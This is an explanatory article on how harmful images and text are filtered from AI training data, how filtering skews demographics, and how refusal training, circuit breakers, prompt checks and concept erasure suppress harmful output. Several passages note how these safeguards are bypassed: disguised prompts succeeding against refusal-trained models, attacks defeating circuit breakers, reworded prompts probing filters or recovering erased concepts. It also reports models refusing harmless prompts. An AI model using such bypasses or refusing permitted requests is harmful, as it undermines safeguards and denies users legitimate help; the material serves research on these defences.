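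Combining classifiers reduces misses but increases false positives. If two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful images and their mistakes are unrelated, a filter that removes whatever either of them flags misses only 0.25%, but its false positive rate is almost the sum of theirs. Real classifiers often share training data and miss the same kinds of images, so the gain is usually smaller. Aubin and colleagues combined three detectors in this way and examined images near the thresholds. The images just above one detector's cut-off were mostly mild or harmless, with nudity typically in sculptures and paintings. Another detector, which gave only a yes or no, rejected many images that were not clearly unsafe.

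### Why DALL·E 3 used narrower filters

A broad filter for sexual content treats a swimsuit advertisement and hardcore pornography as degrees of the same thing, and a threshold low enough to catch all the pornography may remove much of the swimwear. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for the subcategories that mattered most, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. (The system card describes this as lowering the threshold, but the effect was to remove less.)

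The change gave OpenAI more training data. It also reduced the model's bias against generating women, because the broad filter for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. OpenAI suggests that the web may contain more sexualised pictures of women, that the classifier may have learned a bias of its own, or both. For DALL·E 2, it had kept the broad filter and corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

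Narrower filters let more borderline images through. That was easier to accept for DALL·E 3 because users reached it through a service that also checked prompts and generated images. A developer who plans to release the weights cannot rely on those checks.

### Word lists, toxicity scores and trained classifiers

The simplest text filter is a blocklist, which removes any document containing a forbidden word. The best-known case is C4, a large collection of English web pages. Its compilers used a list that was originally meant to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents by topic into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The filter could remove a useful page of health advice because it contained the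 word "sex".

Blocklists also miss abuse that contains no listed word. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that, in the already filtered C4 dataset, a list of toxic terms flagged 0.01% of documents, while a trained classifier flagged 5.75%. Classifier error probably explains some of the difference. The classifier judged each sentence separately and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was, so if it wrongly flagged one sentence in 500, it would flag nearly 6% of harmless documents 30 sentences long. Oddly, of all the collections examined, the word list found the most toxicity in one made up of academic papers.

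Toxicity scores are meant to take account of context. The most widely used come from Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tested it on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled for five kinds of harm. Perspective had a precision of 0.80 but a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of the harmful pages. The test was a little unfair to Perspective, which mainly targets hate, bias and sexual language, because it also covered misinformation, crime and self-harm.

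Mendu and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, a long prompt with definitions and examples. Its precision was 0.87 and its recall 0.79. The same prompt worked poorly with Google's Gemma 2, whose recall was only 0.23. Because running a large model over trillions of words is expensive, the team used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier. HarmFormer agreed with those labels fairly well (precision 0.88, recall 0.81), but it also learned GPT-4o's mistakes. On a separate set of short texts, HarmFormer had much higher recall than Perspective (0.84 against 0.55) but lower precision (0.64 against 0.82).

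Depending on an outside scoring service is also risky because the service can close. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls Perspective the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in language-model research. After it closes, nobody will be able to rerun a filter that used it, and a threshold of 0.8 on its scores will not be equivalent to 0.8 on another tool.

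Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data. Some select documents from trusted sources or block particular websites, and others rely on human reviewers or an internal safety policy that the public cannot inspect. The researchers then compared seven filters by running each on sentences that named real people, taken from a 2024 web crawl, and counting how many of those mentions it removed. The ranges below cover men and women from Western and post-colonial backgrounds.

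| Filter | Mentions removed | What it selected |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 1.6–4.2% | Mostly words about sex and pornography |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4–0.9% | Words about race and women, but also "married to" |
| Perspective API | 0.11–0.13% | 459 sentences, nearly all also flagged by Profanity Check |
| Profanity Check classifier | 0.21–0.89% | 2,155 sentences |
| fastText hate classifier | 0.3–0.9% | 2,649 sentences, about a third also flagged by Profanity Check |
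| Similarity to Wikipedia | 11.2–17.2% | Text unlike an encyclopedia |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1–44.6% | Text unlike pages that Reddit users recommended |

Two filters meant to remove toxicity can therefore remove largely different text. The last two rows are quality filters, which developers sometimes expect to remove abuse as a side effect. Using either would instead have slightly raised the concentration of harmful text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that the other tools had flagged as harmful, and the OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the harmful ones.

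Developers can avoid some of these problems by filtering for each harm separately. *Dolma* (2024), another open text collection, trained separate classifiers for hate and NSFW language, which allows a different threshold for each. It trained the hate classifier to treat merely obscene comments as harmless. EleutherAI's filter for text about biological weapons first uses a word list to select documents, then a slower classifier to judge them.

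A filter can also remove only part of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests this with medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. A filter that deletes whole documents must therefore either lose a lot of unrelated text or leave many medical passages in place. In the experiments, about half of what document filtering removed was not medical. Filtering individual tokens avoids much of that loss. Some developers rewrite harmful passages instead of deleting them.

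### Why violence is harder to specify than nudity

A specification for nudity can be close to a list of body parts. *Haste Makes Waste?* counts an image as unsafe if a detector finds any of five kinds of exposed body part. The rule makes mistakes with statues and medical diagrams, but two people applying it will mostly agree. No similar list works for violence. A knife may be in a kitchen, blood may be in an operating theatre, and a photograph of a frightened crowd may show an atrocity with no knife or blood in it.

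A broad definition can lead a filter to tag harmless images. LAION's second tagging tool covers many kinds of inappropriate image, including weapons, murder and terror, and Schuhmann and colleagues note that it may also tag Halloween costumes, films, games and comics.

For text, Mendu and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing "toxic" pages, which promote or cause harm (such as a call to riot), from "topical" ones, which discuss it (such as a history of riots). GPT-4o found toxic sexual pages with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87, but for hate and violence the figures were 0.73 and 0.61. The latter are rough, because the hand-labelled test had just 43 toxic pages on hate and violence. On a larger test, HarmFormer had a recall of 0.88 for sexual pages and 0.44 for hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on hate and violence to news reports, which repeat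 hateful statements and describe attacks without endorsing them.

The problem is worse when topical pages outnumber toxic ones. In a sample of a million pages from Common Crawl, GPT-4o labelled 2.2% as toxic for sexual content and 0.5% as topical. For hate and violence, it labelled 0.2% as toxic and 1.2% as topical. Suppose a filter catches 80% of toxic pages, wrongly flags 10% of topical ones and makes no other mistakes. Its precision would be about 97% for sexual content and 57% for hate and violence. In FineWeb, a cleaned web collection with more news, 0.3% of pages were toxic for hate and violence and 3.5% were topical, so the filter's precision would be 41%. These prevalence figures depend on the same model that struggled with violence, but its errors can't easily explain such a large difference between the two categories.

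Word lists miss some kinds of toxic material. C4, which was filtered with one, had a much smaller share of toxic sexual pages than the raw crawl (0.5% against 2.2%), but a slightly larger share of toxic pages about hate and violence (0.3% against 0.2%).

With images, the distinction between topical and toxic is harder to apply and may be the wrong one. The same photograph of a bleeding man could come from a newspaper or from a website that collects gore for entertainment, and OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 used only the image. A filter that also used the caption to recognise and keep journalism would still leave the generator with a clear example of an injury. A developer who wants the generator to be unable to draw realistic wounds therefore has to remove the newspaper's photograph too, while one who only wants to avoid unrequested gore can keep most news photographs and remove the gore sites.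 These goals need different specifications and different examples from the start.

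## Finding and correcting the demographic skew a filter creates

To check its filters for DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE with the same settings, one on all the images and one on only those the filters kept. The filtered model produced less graphic and explicit material, as the company expected. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only images of men. The unfiltered model also favoured men, but less strongly.

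OpenAI suspected two reasons why filtering out sex and violence could affect how a model depicts company directors. First, even if a dataset contains as many women as men, it may show women in sexualised contexts more often, so an accurate filter would still remove more pictures of women. Birhane and colleagues found such sexualised contexts when they searched LAION-400M, a dataset drawn from the web. Second, the classifier may be biased because of how the company built it or defined its categories, and may flag harmless pictures of women. Better labels could correct a biased classifier, but the filter would still remove the pictures of women that really were pornographic.

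### Counting captions before and after

OpenAI's filters examined only images, but every image had a caption, so the company counted a few words, such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", in the captions before and after filtering. Counting them across hundreds of millions of captions took a few minutes. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by only 6%.

That is a smaller change than the pictures of chief executives would suggest. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still account for about 48% of the mentions afterwards. The filters may have removed a larger share of women from the kinds of picture the model used to learn what a chief executive looks like, or the model may have amplified a modest change in its data. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, and it gave no counts for the generated images.

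Counting words in captions is easy, but it only approximates who is in the pictures. The caption "our new director at her desk", for example, doesn't contain the word "woman". Counting the people themselves is now feasible, as Girrbach and colleagues showed with LAION-400M. About 42% of the detected figures were men and 35% were women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Their gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on its test set. Race was much harder to classify. The classifier agreed with human annotators only moderately (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but two humans agreed hardly any better (0.65).

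### Weighting the images that remain

OpenAI wanted the filtered data to resemble the unfiltered data again, apart from the harmful images, so that filtering would add no bias, but it did not try to make the data fair.

In the company's example, a dataset has 100 pictures each of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. That leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs, so a model trained on them would probably draw cats twice as often as dogs. Multiplying the training error on each dog picture by 2 restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing the model each dog picture twice.

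Real images don't come sorted into two kinds, so each image $x$ needs its own weight $w(x)$. Let $p_U(x)$ be how common such an image is in the unfiltered data and $p_F(x)$ how common it is in the filtered data. If $\ell(x)$ is the model's error on the image, the weighted average error over the filtered data should equal the ordinary average over the unfiltered data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\big[w(x)\,\ell(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim U}\big[\ell(x)\big]$$

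This holds when $w(x)=p_U(x)/p_F(x)$, provided that the filter has left at least some images of every kind.

Nobody can calculate $p_U$ or $p_F$ for a photograph, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI drew equal numbers of images from the two datasets and trained a classifier to predict which dataset each came from. With equal numbers, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)=\frac{p_U(x)}{p_U(x)+p_F(x)}$$

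and dividing this by the corresponding probability for the filtered data gives the weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier puts the probability that an image came from the unfiltered data at 0.8, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the pet example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so the classifier should output 0.6 for a dog, which gives a weight of 1.5. For a cat it should output 3/7, which gives a weight of 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

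The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A powerful one might learn the exact rule that the filter applies. If the filter had kept 95% of the data, every surviving image would then be more common in the filtered data than in the unfiltered data by the same factor, and would get a weight of 0.95. Pictures of men and women would count equally, so the correction would do nothing. A weaker classifier can't predict whether the filter would remove a particular photograph of a woman, but it can detect that photographs of that kind have become rarer. OpenAI used a linear probe, which computes a single weighted sum of the numbers that a small CLIP model produces for an image. A classifier can also be too weak. One that learned nothing would output 0.5 for every image and give each a weight of 1.

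OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model using these weights. On the prompts where it had found bias, the model's pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model. The company also recounted the caption words, counting each in proportion to its image's weight. The reductions for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% for one word and –1% (a slight increase) for the other. OpenAI's post lists the two words in an inconsistent order, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which. (The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* takes the 1% to be the figure for "woman".) Most of the other words that OpenAI checked improved too. This is decent evidence that the weights work, because they came from the images alone and still corrected the word counts in the captions.

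Reweighting can give more influence to harmful images that the filter missed, and these counts would not reveal it. The largest weights go to the surviving images that most resemble the deleted ones, so a missed pornographic picture might count four times. OpenAI reported that the weights improved the balance between men and women, but did not report whether they also brought back some explicit output. A developer who copies the method should therefore repeat the tests for harmful output after reweighting.

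A large weight also adds no variety, because it only makes the model learn more from the same image. In the same post, OpenAI reported that the training images its models copied all had many near-duplicates in the data. Large weights might also encourage copying, although OpenAI did not report this.

Even a perfect correction would only have restored the bias of the original data, which had too many male chief executives. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used narrower filters and also adjusted prompts. An early version mostly produced pictures of people who were white, young and female, so results for "a ceo" are a poor guide to a model's overall balance. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT, which rewrites users' requests before the image model receives them, to describe people more diversely. The score on an internal test rose from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewriting step raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI left that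 step out at launch, partly because it slowed the service. Rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none. It is also of little use for an open-weight model, because users can skip it.

### Filters that are not looking for harm

A harm filter may be only a small part of what shapes a dataset. OpenAI's harm filter removed about 5% of the images, while LAION's CLIP filter removed around 90%. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured whom a CLIP filter excludes. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from DataComp CommonPool, already filtered for NSFW content, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. They compared pass rates, the share of each group's images that survived.

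Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words. For gender and age, the researchers ran 100,000 images through Amazon's face-analysis service and used the 11,000 or so that contained exactly one face. The sample had 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Images of older women passed less often than those of older men, but among children and teenagers, images of boys passed less often than those of girls. Material from non-Western websites and in most non-Western languages also passed less often, partly because CLIP had learned from English captions. The pass rate was 48% for pairs with English captions and 30% overall.

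Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups already scarce in the data lose a larger share of their examples. The gender result is fairly solid. They repeated the measurement by comparing faces with a database of people who had stated their own gender and race, and by that method the male surplus grew from 26% to 39%. Race fits the pattern less well. White faces made up two-thirds of the sample but passed less often than Black or Latino faces, and Asian faces passed least often. The study also can't establish that CLIP itself disfavours any group, because some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions.

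Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men than when they mentioned women, which bears on the chief executives. Captions containing "queen" or "girl" showed the opposite pattern. A filter like this could reduce the number of pictures of women at work even if it doesn't screen for sexual content. A developer who compares the data only before and after the harm filter would miss this effect.

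### Small groups and violent contexts

A filter that removes only a small share of a dataset can't remove much of a large group, but it could remove all of a small one. The three NSFW detectors that Aubin and colleagues ran on MONET removed about 1% of the images. If women appear in 20% of a collection, a filter that removes 1% of the images can remove at most 5% of the images of women. If a group appears in only 0.1% of the images, the same filter could remove all of them. *SoUnD Framework* (2023) examined the words and images associated with queer identity terms in LAION-400M. It warns that filtering sexual content may remove nearly half of the instances of some terms, and that developers may need to rebalance the data afterwards.

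A violence filter that removes soldiers and bombed streets would probably remove many of the Middle Eastern men in LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues searched the dataset for captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than their overall share would predict. The figure was 51% for people whom a classifier labelled Black and 206% for those it labelled Middle Eastern. Weapons and the military were also among the topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men. This evidence is indirect, because a crime word in a caption doesn't mean that the image is violent.

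If one filter removes sexualised women and the other removes armed men, a developer who runs both and counts only "man" and "woman" may see balanced totals even though both groups have lost pictures. It is safer to count after each filter separately, and to count combinations such as "woman" with "office". Average quality scores can't replace these counts, because a score averaged over thousands of pictures can hide a decline that affects only one group. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering had no measurable effect on three standard scores of image quality, but that result doesn't rule out such a decline.

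### Whose text a filter removes

For text, the clearest measurements are of C4's blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* used a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed.

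But the blocklist was not the main cause of the shortage. African American English makes up 0.07% of the finished dataset, and these removal rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. Either the crawl contained very little of it, or the model used to detect it, which was trained on tweets, fails to recognise it on web pages.

The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned any other identity the study checked. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled documents were therefore of the kind the list was meant to remove, but the list also deleted much of the ordinary writing on the subject.

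Stranisci and Hardmeier brought the evidence up to date in 2026 by breaking down the losses from their seven text filters by gender and origin. These are some of the results for people from Western countries:

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| fastText hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Profanity Check | 0.21% | 0.89% |
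| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% |

All the filters aimed at harm removed women at a higher rate than men, although with Perspective the difference was tiny. The men removed had much the same occupations as men in the unfiltered data, but the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. This suggests that women were removed more often because the data themselves show them in sexual contexts more often, as OpenAI suspected, though it does not rule out bias in the classifiers.

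The effect on the overall balance was small. The unfiltered text mentioned 3.84 Western men for every Western woman, and C4's list would raise that to 3.92. The OpenWebText quality filter would lower it to 3.18, because it removes more mentions of men. The test covered only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things, so it didn't measure the effect on text about anyone else.

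DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* tested whether a skew of this kind reaches the finished model. The researchers trained language models on C4 after removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the data. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next word fragment. The model trained on all of C4 had nearly the same loss on text about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for female actors.

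Among ethnic groups, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the model trained on all of C4 had predicted best. So a filter can create a new bias as well as enlarge an existing one. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for those in White-aligned English.

### Suppression can cause the same skew

Keeping the data and suppressing harmful output later does not avoid demographic skew. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One fine-tuned the model on non-toxic text. Two steered its word choice during generation, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a second, smaller language model. The last generated ten continuations and returned the least toxic.

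The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With the classifier-steered method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Increasing the strength of the method that used a second language model widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity on African American English was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English without the method, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

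Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared the altered models' continuations with the original GPT-2's for 50 prompts in each dialect. The altered models wrote less toxic text but stayed on topic less well when the prompt was in African American English. Current chatbots use refusal training, which is not one of the four methods, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

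Measuring skew in a suppressed model is also harder than it looks. Suppose a filter on a model's output blocks 99 out of every 100 texts that mention women. The DeepMind team proved that if a filter lets through at least a share $\epsilon$ of every kind of text, it can't raise the loss per word fragment on a text of $n$ fragments by more than

$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

For a text of 100 fragments and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.05, which would be easy to dismiss. A small gap in loss therefore does not rule out bias, though a large one is good evidence of it. Toxicity scores, by contrast, can overstate harm. Of the outputs from DeepMind's most strictly filtered model that Perspective still scored as toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay", and human raters judged most of the highest-scoring outputs to be harmless. A developer who kept lowering that score would mainly be teaching the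 model to avoid the word.

Xu and colleagues trace the skew to the labelled comments from which all four methods learn what is toxic. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and because much real abuse targets minorities, the names of those groups appear in toxic comments. Filters trained on similar labels learn the same errors, so switching between filtering and suppression doesn't avoid them. The errors are easier to fix after suppression, though, because the developer can correct the labels and repeat a short stage of training, whereas after filtering the model still has to learn from the text or pictures it never saw.

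## How harmful output is suppressed after training

Suppression is applied to a language model that has already learned from the harmful material in its training data. Some methods change which answers the model is likely to give, some change its internal activity, and others leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs.

### Training a language model to refuse

The simplest refusal training, which Meta used first for Llama 2, continues the word prediction of pretraining on written examples. It raises the probability of each token of a refusal $y$, given the harmful request $x$ and the tokens before it:

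$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a token. This method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model only on good answers, so the training data includes no examples of what to avoid.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred ($y_+$) and one rejected ($y_-$). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves, without the separate reward model that Meta used for Llama 2. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give its loss:

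$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. It falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely than the frozen copy does, or the rejected answer less likely. The loss can fall without the model losing the ability to write the rejected answer.

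In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests: example refusals, examples that include written reasoning about whether the request is harmful, and preference pairs (using ORPO, a relative of DPO). In the table, the first figure is the attack success rate on 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised. The second is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

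| Refusal training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Example refusals | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preference pairs | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Training on example refusals alone did badly on both harmful and harmless prompts. Llama still complied with a third of the harmful prompts and refused well over half of the harmless ones. Training on preference pairs gave the lowest attack success rate for all three models, but part of the difference may come from the data, because this method needed a different set of training prompts. The refusal figures are also rough because the researchers counted refusals by matching phrases.

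### Redirecting the activity inside the model

Circuit breaking, described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), changes the characteristic activity that harmful text produces in a model's layers. This activity consists of the numbers the layers compute on the way to the next word. During training, the model and a frozen copy process the same harmful text, and the training pushes the model's activity in a direction unrelated to the copy's. On harmless text, the training keeps the activity of the two similar, so that the model retains its ordinary abilities. The altered model should be unable to continue a harmful answer, whatever prompt started it.

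When the researchers gave a circuit-broken Llama 3 model the opening of a harmful answer, its internal activations changed as intended. They also often grew much larger, which the training had not aimed for. Leaving examples of ordinary refusals out of the harmless training text made the model more robust but less capable.

A developer could instead leave the model's internal activity unchanged, monitor it for signs of harm and stop the answer when they appear. This works only while the developer runs the monitor, whereas circuit breaking is built into the weights and so still applies when someone else runs the model. Schwinn (2024) argues in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original claims of robustness may be too strong, because attacks with direct access to the model's inputs defeated the method in every test.

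### Checking prompts and pictures

Image services commonly check a prompt by converting it into a list of numbers and comparing that with the lists for known unsafe prompts. If the similarity passes a threshold, the service refuses. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disciplined Diffusion* that a strict threshold blocks harmless requests, and they cite safety checks that wrongly flagged up to 99% of them. They also point out that a clear yes or no lets an attacker see whether a reworded prompt has got through. Their alternative finds the part of the picture most closely linked to the harmful concept and edits only that part, so the user still receives an image.

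A harmless-looking prompt can produce a harmful picture. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) collected 4,703 real user prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, a set they called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time. A list of forbidden words would have stopped very few of these prompts.

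Checking the finished picture catches more, but users could easily disable the NSFW checker that came with the first Stable Diffusion release.

### Steering a picture away from a concept

Safe Latent Diffusion intervenes while the picture is still forming. It builds on classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. During training, the developer sometimes leaves out the caption, so that the denoiser learns to estimate noise both with and without one. At each step of generation, it makes both estimates for the unfinished picture $z_t$. The difference between them is what the prompt $p$ contributes, and guidance exaggerates it by a factor $s_g$:

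$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+s_g\big(\epsilon(z_t,p)-\epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

Safe Latent Diffusion adds another estimate, made with a written description $S$ of what the picture should not contain. The default description lists 20 items, including violence, suffering, nudity, blood and weapons. The difference between this estimate and the one without a prompt points towards the unsafe concept, so the method subtracts a multiple of it:

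$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+s_g\big(\epsilon(z_t,p)-\epsilon(z_t)-\gamma\big),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,S)-\epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

Each estimate contains thousands of numbers, and the factor $\mu$ decides separately for each how much to subtract:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;s_S\,|\epsilon(z_t,p)-\epsilon(z_t,S)|\big)&\text{where }\epsilon(z_t,p)-\epsilon(z_t,S)<\lambda\\[2pt]0&\text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

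(The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the surrounding text describes a factor capped at 1.) The threshold $\lambda$ is meant to identify the places where the prompt would lead towards the unsafe concept. Raising $\lambda$ or the safety scale $s_S$ strengthens the intervention.

Suppose that for one of these numbers the estimate is 0.10 with no prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.50 with the unsafe description. With $s_g=5$, ordinary guidance gives $0.10+5\times0.20=1.10$. The prompt's estimate is below the unsafe one, so it meets the condition for intervention, and with $s_S=1000$ the factor $\mu$ reaches its cap of 1. This makes $\gamma=0.40$ and the guided value $0.10+5\times(0.20-0.40)=-0.90$, so the step moves away from the unsafe concept even though the user's prompt pointed towards it.

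Two refinements limit the damage to the rest of the picture. The method makes no corrections during a warm-up period, usually the first 5 to 20 of about 50 steps, so that the overall composition can form. It also keeps a running average of $\gamma$, starting during the warm-up, and adds a fraction of it to later corrections. This momentum strengthens corrections that point the same way over successive steps, as they do when unsafe content fills much of the picture.

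Schramowski and colleagues offer four strengths of suppression. The weakest usually removes superficial blood splatters, but severe injuries need a stronger setting. For nudity, the medium setting tends to add a bikini and the strong one a dress. A user who wanted a realistic picture of a medic treating a wounded man would therefore lose more of the wound at each stronger setting.

The method works only if the model has learned what the description means. If it had learned nothing about blood, adding the word "blood" would hardly change its estimate. In the example, the unsafe estimate would stay near 0.10, $\gamma$ would be close to 0, and the method would subtract almost nothing. Schramowski and colleagues accept this and advise developers not to remove all inappropriate images from the training data.

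Their own results weaken that advice a little. Guidance also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had strictly filtered sexual images out of the training data. Filtering and guidance together reduced nudity more than guidance alone did on the unfiltered version 1.4. Evidently, filtering still left the model with enough knowledge of such images for guidance to work. Its text encoder was trained on unfiltered data, which may have helped.

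### Erasing a concept from an image model

Guidance happens at generation time, so a user with the weights can leave it out. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, moved the same arithmetic into training. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), aims to make an image $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with a concept $c$:

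$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\eta$ for the strength of erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$, the ratio between how likely the image is with and without the concept in the prompt. A diffusion model's noise estimates are, in effect, the slopes of these log-probabilities, which lets ESD turn the goal into a target for the denoiser:

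$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\big)$$

A frozen copy of the model supplies the estimates with and without the concept as a prompt, which are used to calculate the target. The trainable copy generates a partly finished picture of the concept, and training reduces the squared difference between its estimate for that concept and the target. If the frozen copy's estimate is 0.10 without a prompt and 0.50 for "nudity", the target with $\eta=1$ is $-0.30$, which is as far below the estimate without a prompt as the estimate for "nudity" was above it. After 1,000 small updates, prompting the trained copy for nudity moves its output away from nudity.

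ESD needs no new images because the original model provides all the examples. Like guidance, it therefore depends on what the model has already learned, but only during the erasure.

The effect also depends on which weights change. Cross-attention layers connect the words of a prompt to parts of the picture. ESD-x, which changes only those layers, removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and leaves other artists' styles mostly intact. ESD-u, which changes the other layers, removes his style whether or not the prompt names him, but also damages similar styles. Gandikota and colleagues chose ESD-u for nudity because prompts often produce it without mentioning it.

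Some researchers claimed that users could not circumvent concept erasure even with access to the model's weights, but later work does not support this. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Truong et al., 2026) explains that most methods erase a keyword, while people can describe the same concept in many other ways, so a rephrased prompt can recover a concept that seemed to be gone. Erasing a keyword can also damage related concepts. The model's representations of "man" and "woman" overlap because both involve faces and bodies, so erasing one makes the model worse at drawing the other. A developer who erases a broad concept should therefore repeat the demographic counts that a data filter requires.

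To reduce both problems, Pham and colleagues replace the single keyword with many prompts that place the concept in ordinary situations. They pair each prompt with a harmless one that differs only in the concept, then train the edited model to match its output for the first prompt to the original model's output for the second. Because both prompts share the same situation, training is less likely to erase nearby concepts as well. This method erased the target concept more effectively, preserved unrelated concepts better and made the erased concept harder to recover.

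Newer image generators have made erasure harder. Older Stable Diffusion models estimate noise with a network called a U-Net, while FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use transformers, the design behind most language models, to estimate a velocity, the direction in which to move from noise towards a picture. The original ESD procedure is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason, but its idea can be adapted, so *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) goes too far in calling ESD fundamentally incompatible with that model. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes the same target with velocities in place of noise estimates, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) includes ESD among its baselines for erasure in flow-matching models.

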